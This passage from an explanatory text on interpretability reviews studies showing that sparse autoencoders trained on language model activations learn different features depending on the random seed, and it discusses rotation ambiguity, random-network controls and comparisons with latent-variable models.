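Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They matched the two SAEs' features one to one and counted a match as shared if the cosine between the features' directions was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30%. The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the others.

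The overlap was lower for larger SAEs and higher after longer training. It was also higher for SAEs that use a penalty to keep activations sparse than for those that keep a fixed number of the largest activations. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found an overlap of more than 90%, but they used smaller SAEs with the sparsity penalty.

Features that did not recur could still be easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 on a test of how well an explanation predicts which texts activate the feature. The closest feature in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the first SAE would have had no reason to doubt the country-name feature.

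Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Most features recurred in either nearly every run or almost none. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used other models and also required the encoder directions to match.

A cosine of 0.7 is also a lenient threshold, because it allows directions to be about 45 degrees apart. By this standard, a model that found size and elongation would count as having found height and width again. Chance doesn't explain the matches, since unrelated directions in a space of several hundred dimensions have cosines close to zero, but some of the recurring features may be recognisably different between runs.

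### Failed training or a free choice of axes?

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the SAE's loss. Gerasimov and colleagues give an explanation closer to the rotation problem. They found that the unstable features of different runs cover nearly the same subspace, even though the individual directions differ. Suppose one SAE has three features at right angles, and another has a feature midway between all three. Its cosine with each is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so it counts as new, although it lies in the space the three span.

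Better training might remove poor local optima, but it would not remove a free choice of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with known features in a low-dimensional region. The SAEs recovered the region but not the individual features. This supports the free choice of axes as the explanation for data of that kind, though local optima may still contribute in real language models.

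The unstable features were also less important. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of features and measured how much this damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token prediction. Removing stable features did far more harm, even when they removed four times as many unstable features because those were less active. Unstable features tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable features and 32% of those for stable features.

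As a remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Its features are more reproducible, but they were chosen because they recurred, so their recurrence is no longer independent evidence that they are correct. The further training also made some of the features less stable, which suggests that the less reproducible directions help with reconstruction.

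### Interpretable features in random networks

Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can also produce features with plausible automatic explanations. An untrained network has learned nothing about language, so these features can't be concepts it learned in training. Gerasimov and colleagues cite this result as a reason to use random networks as a control, much as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps.

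Even a random network usually turns different words into different vectors, so its activations still contain information about the text. For example, an SAE could find a direction that responds to percent signs. The explanation "percent signs" would be accurate because it describes a pattern in the input that remains after random processing.

Simple features of this kind may be common in trained models too, so a high explanation score is weak evidence on its own. It is still some evidence, because stable features had 4.5 times as many perfect scores as unstable ones. The removal test of Gerasimov and colleagues is harder to pass for the wrong reason, because a random network already predicts the next token no better than chance, and removing a feature can't make its predictions comparably worse.

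### Where the comparison with latent variables breaks down

Researchers name both SAE features and latent variables after training, and both can change when only the random seed changes. They also share the scaling problem that made GIN's spectrum unreliable. Lu and colleagues note that an SAE could shrink its activations towards zero and enlarge the decoder weights to compensate. Paulo and Belrose explain that the usual training method prevents this by giving every decoder column a length of one, so an activation of 3 contributes a vector of length 3 to the reconstruction for any feature.

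Unlike a VAE or a flow, however, an ordinary SAE has no distribution over its features, so it can't generate new activations by itself, and the theorems about conditioning variables don't apply to it directly. It assumes only that a few features are active at a time. This excludes many rotations, because a rotated set of directions usually needs more active features to represent the same vector. But the seed experiments show that sparsity as used in practice doesn't determine every feature.

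"True" also has a different meaning for an SAE. Its data are the activations of another network, so a true feature would be a quantity that that other network uses, whether or not it matches anything in the world.

Interventions are much easier with a language model than with handwriting, because a researcher can change the model's activations directly and observe what it predicts next. Such an experiment can show that a direction affects the model's predictions, but not that it is the only correct direction. Another sparse autoencoder may divide the same subspace along different axes, and changing the activations along those would affect the predictions too.
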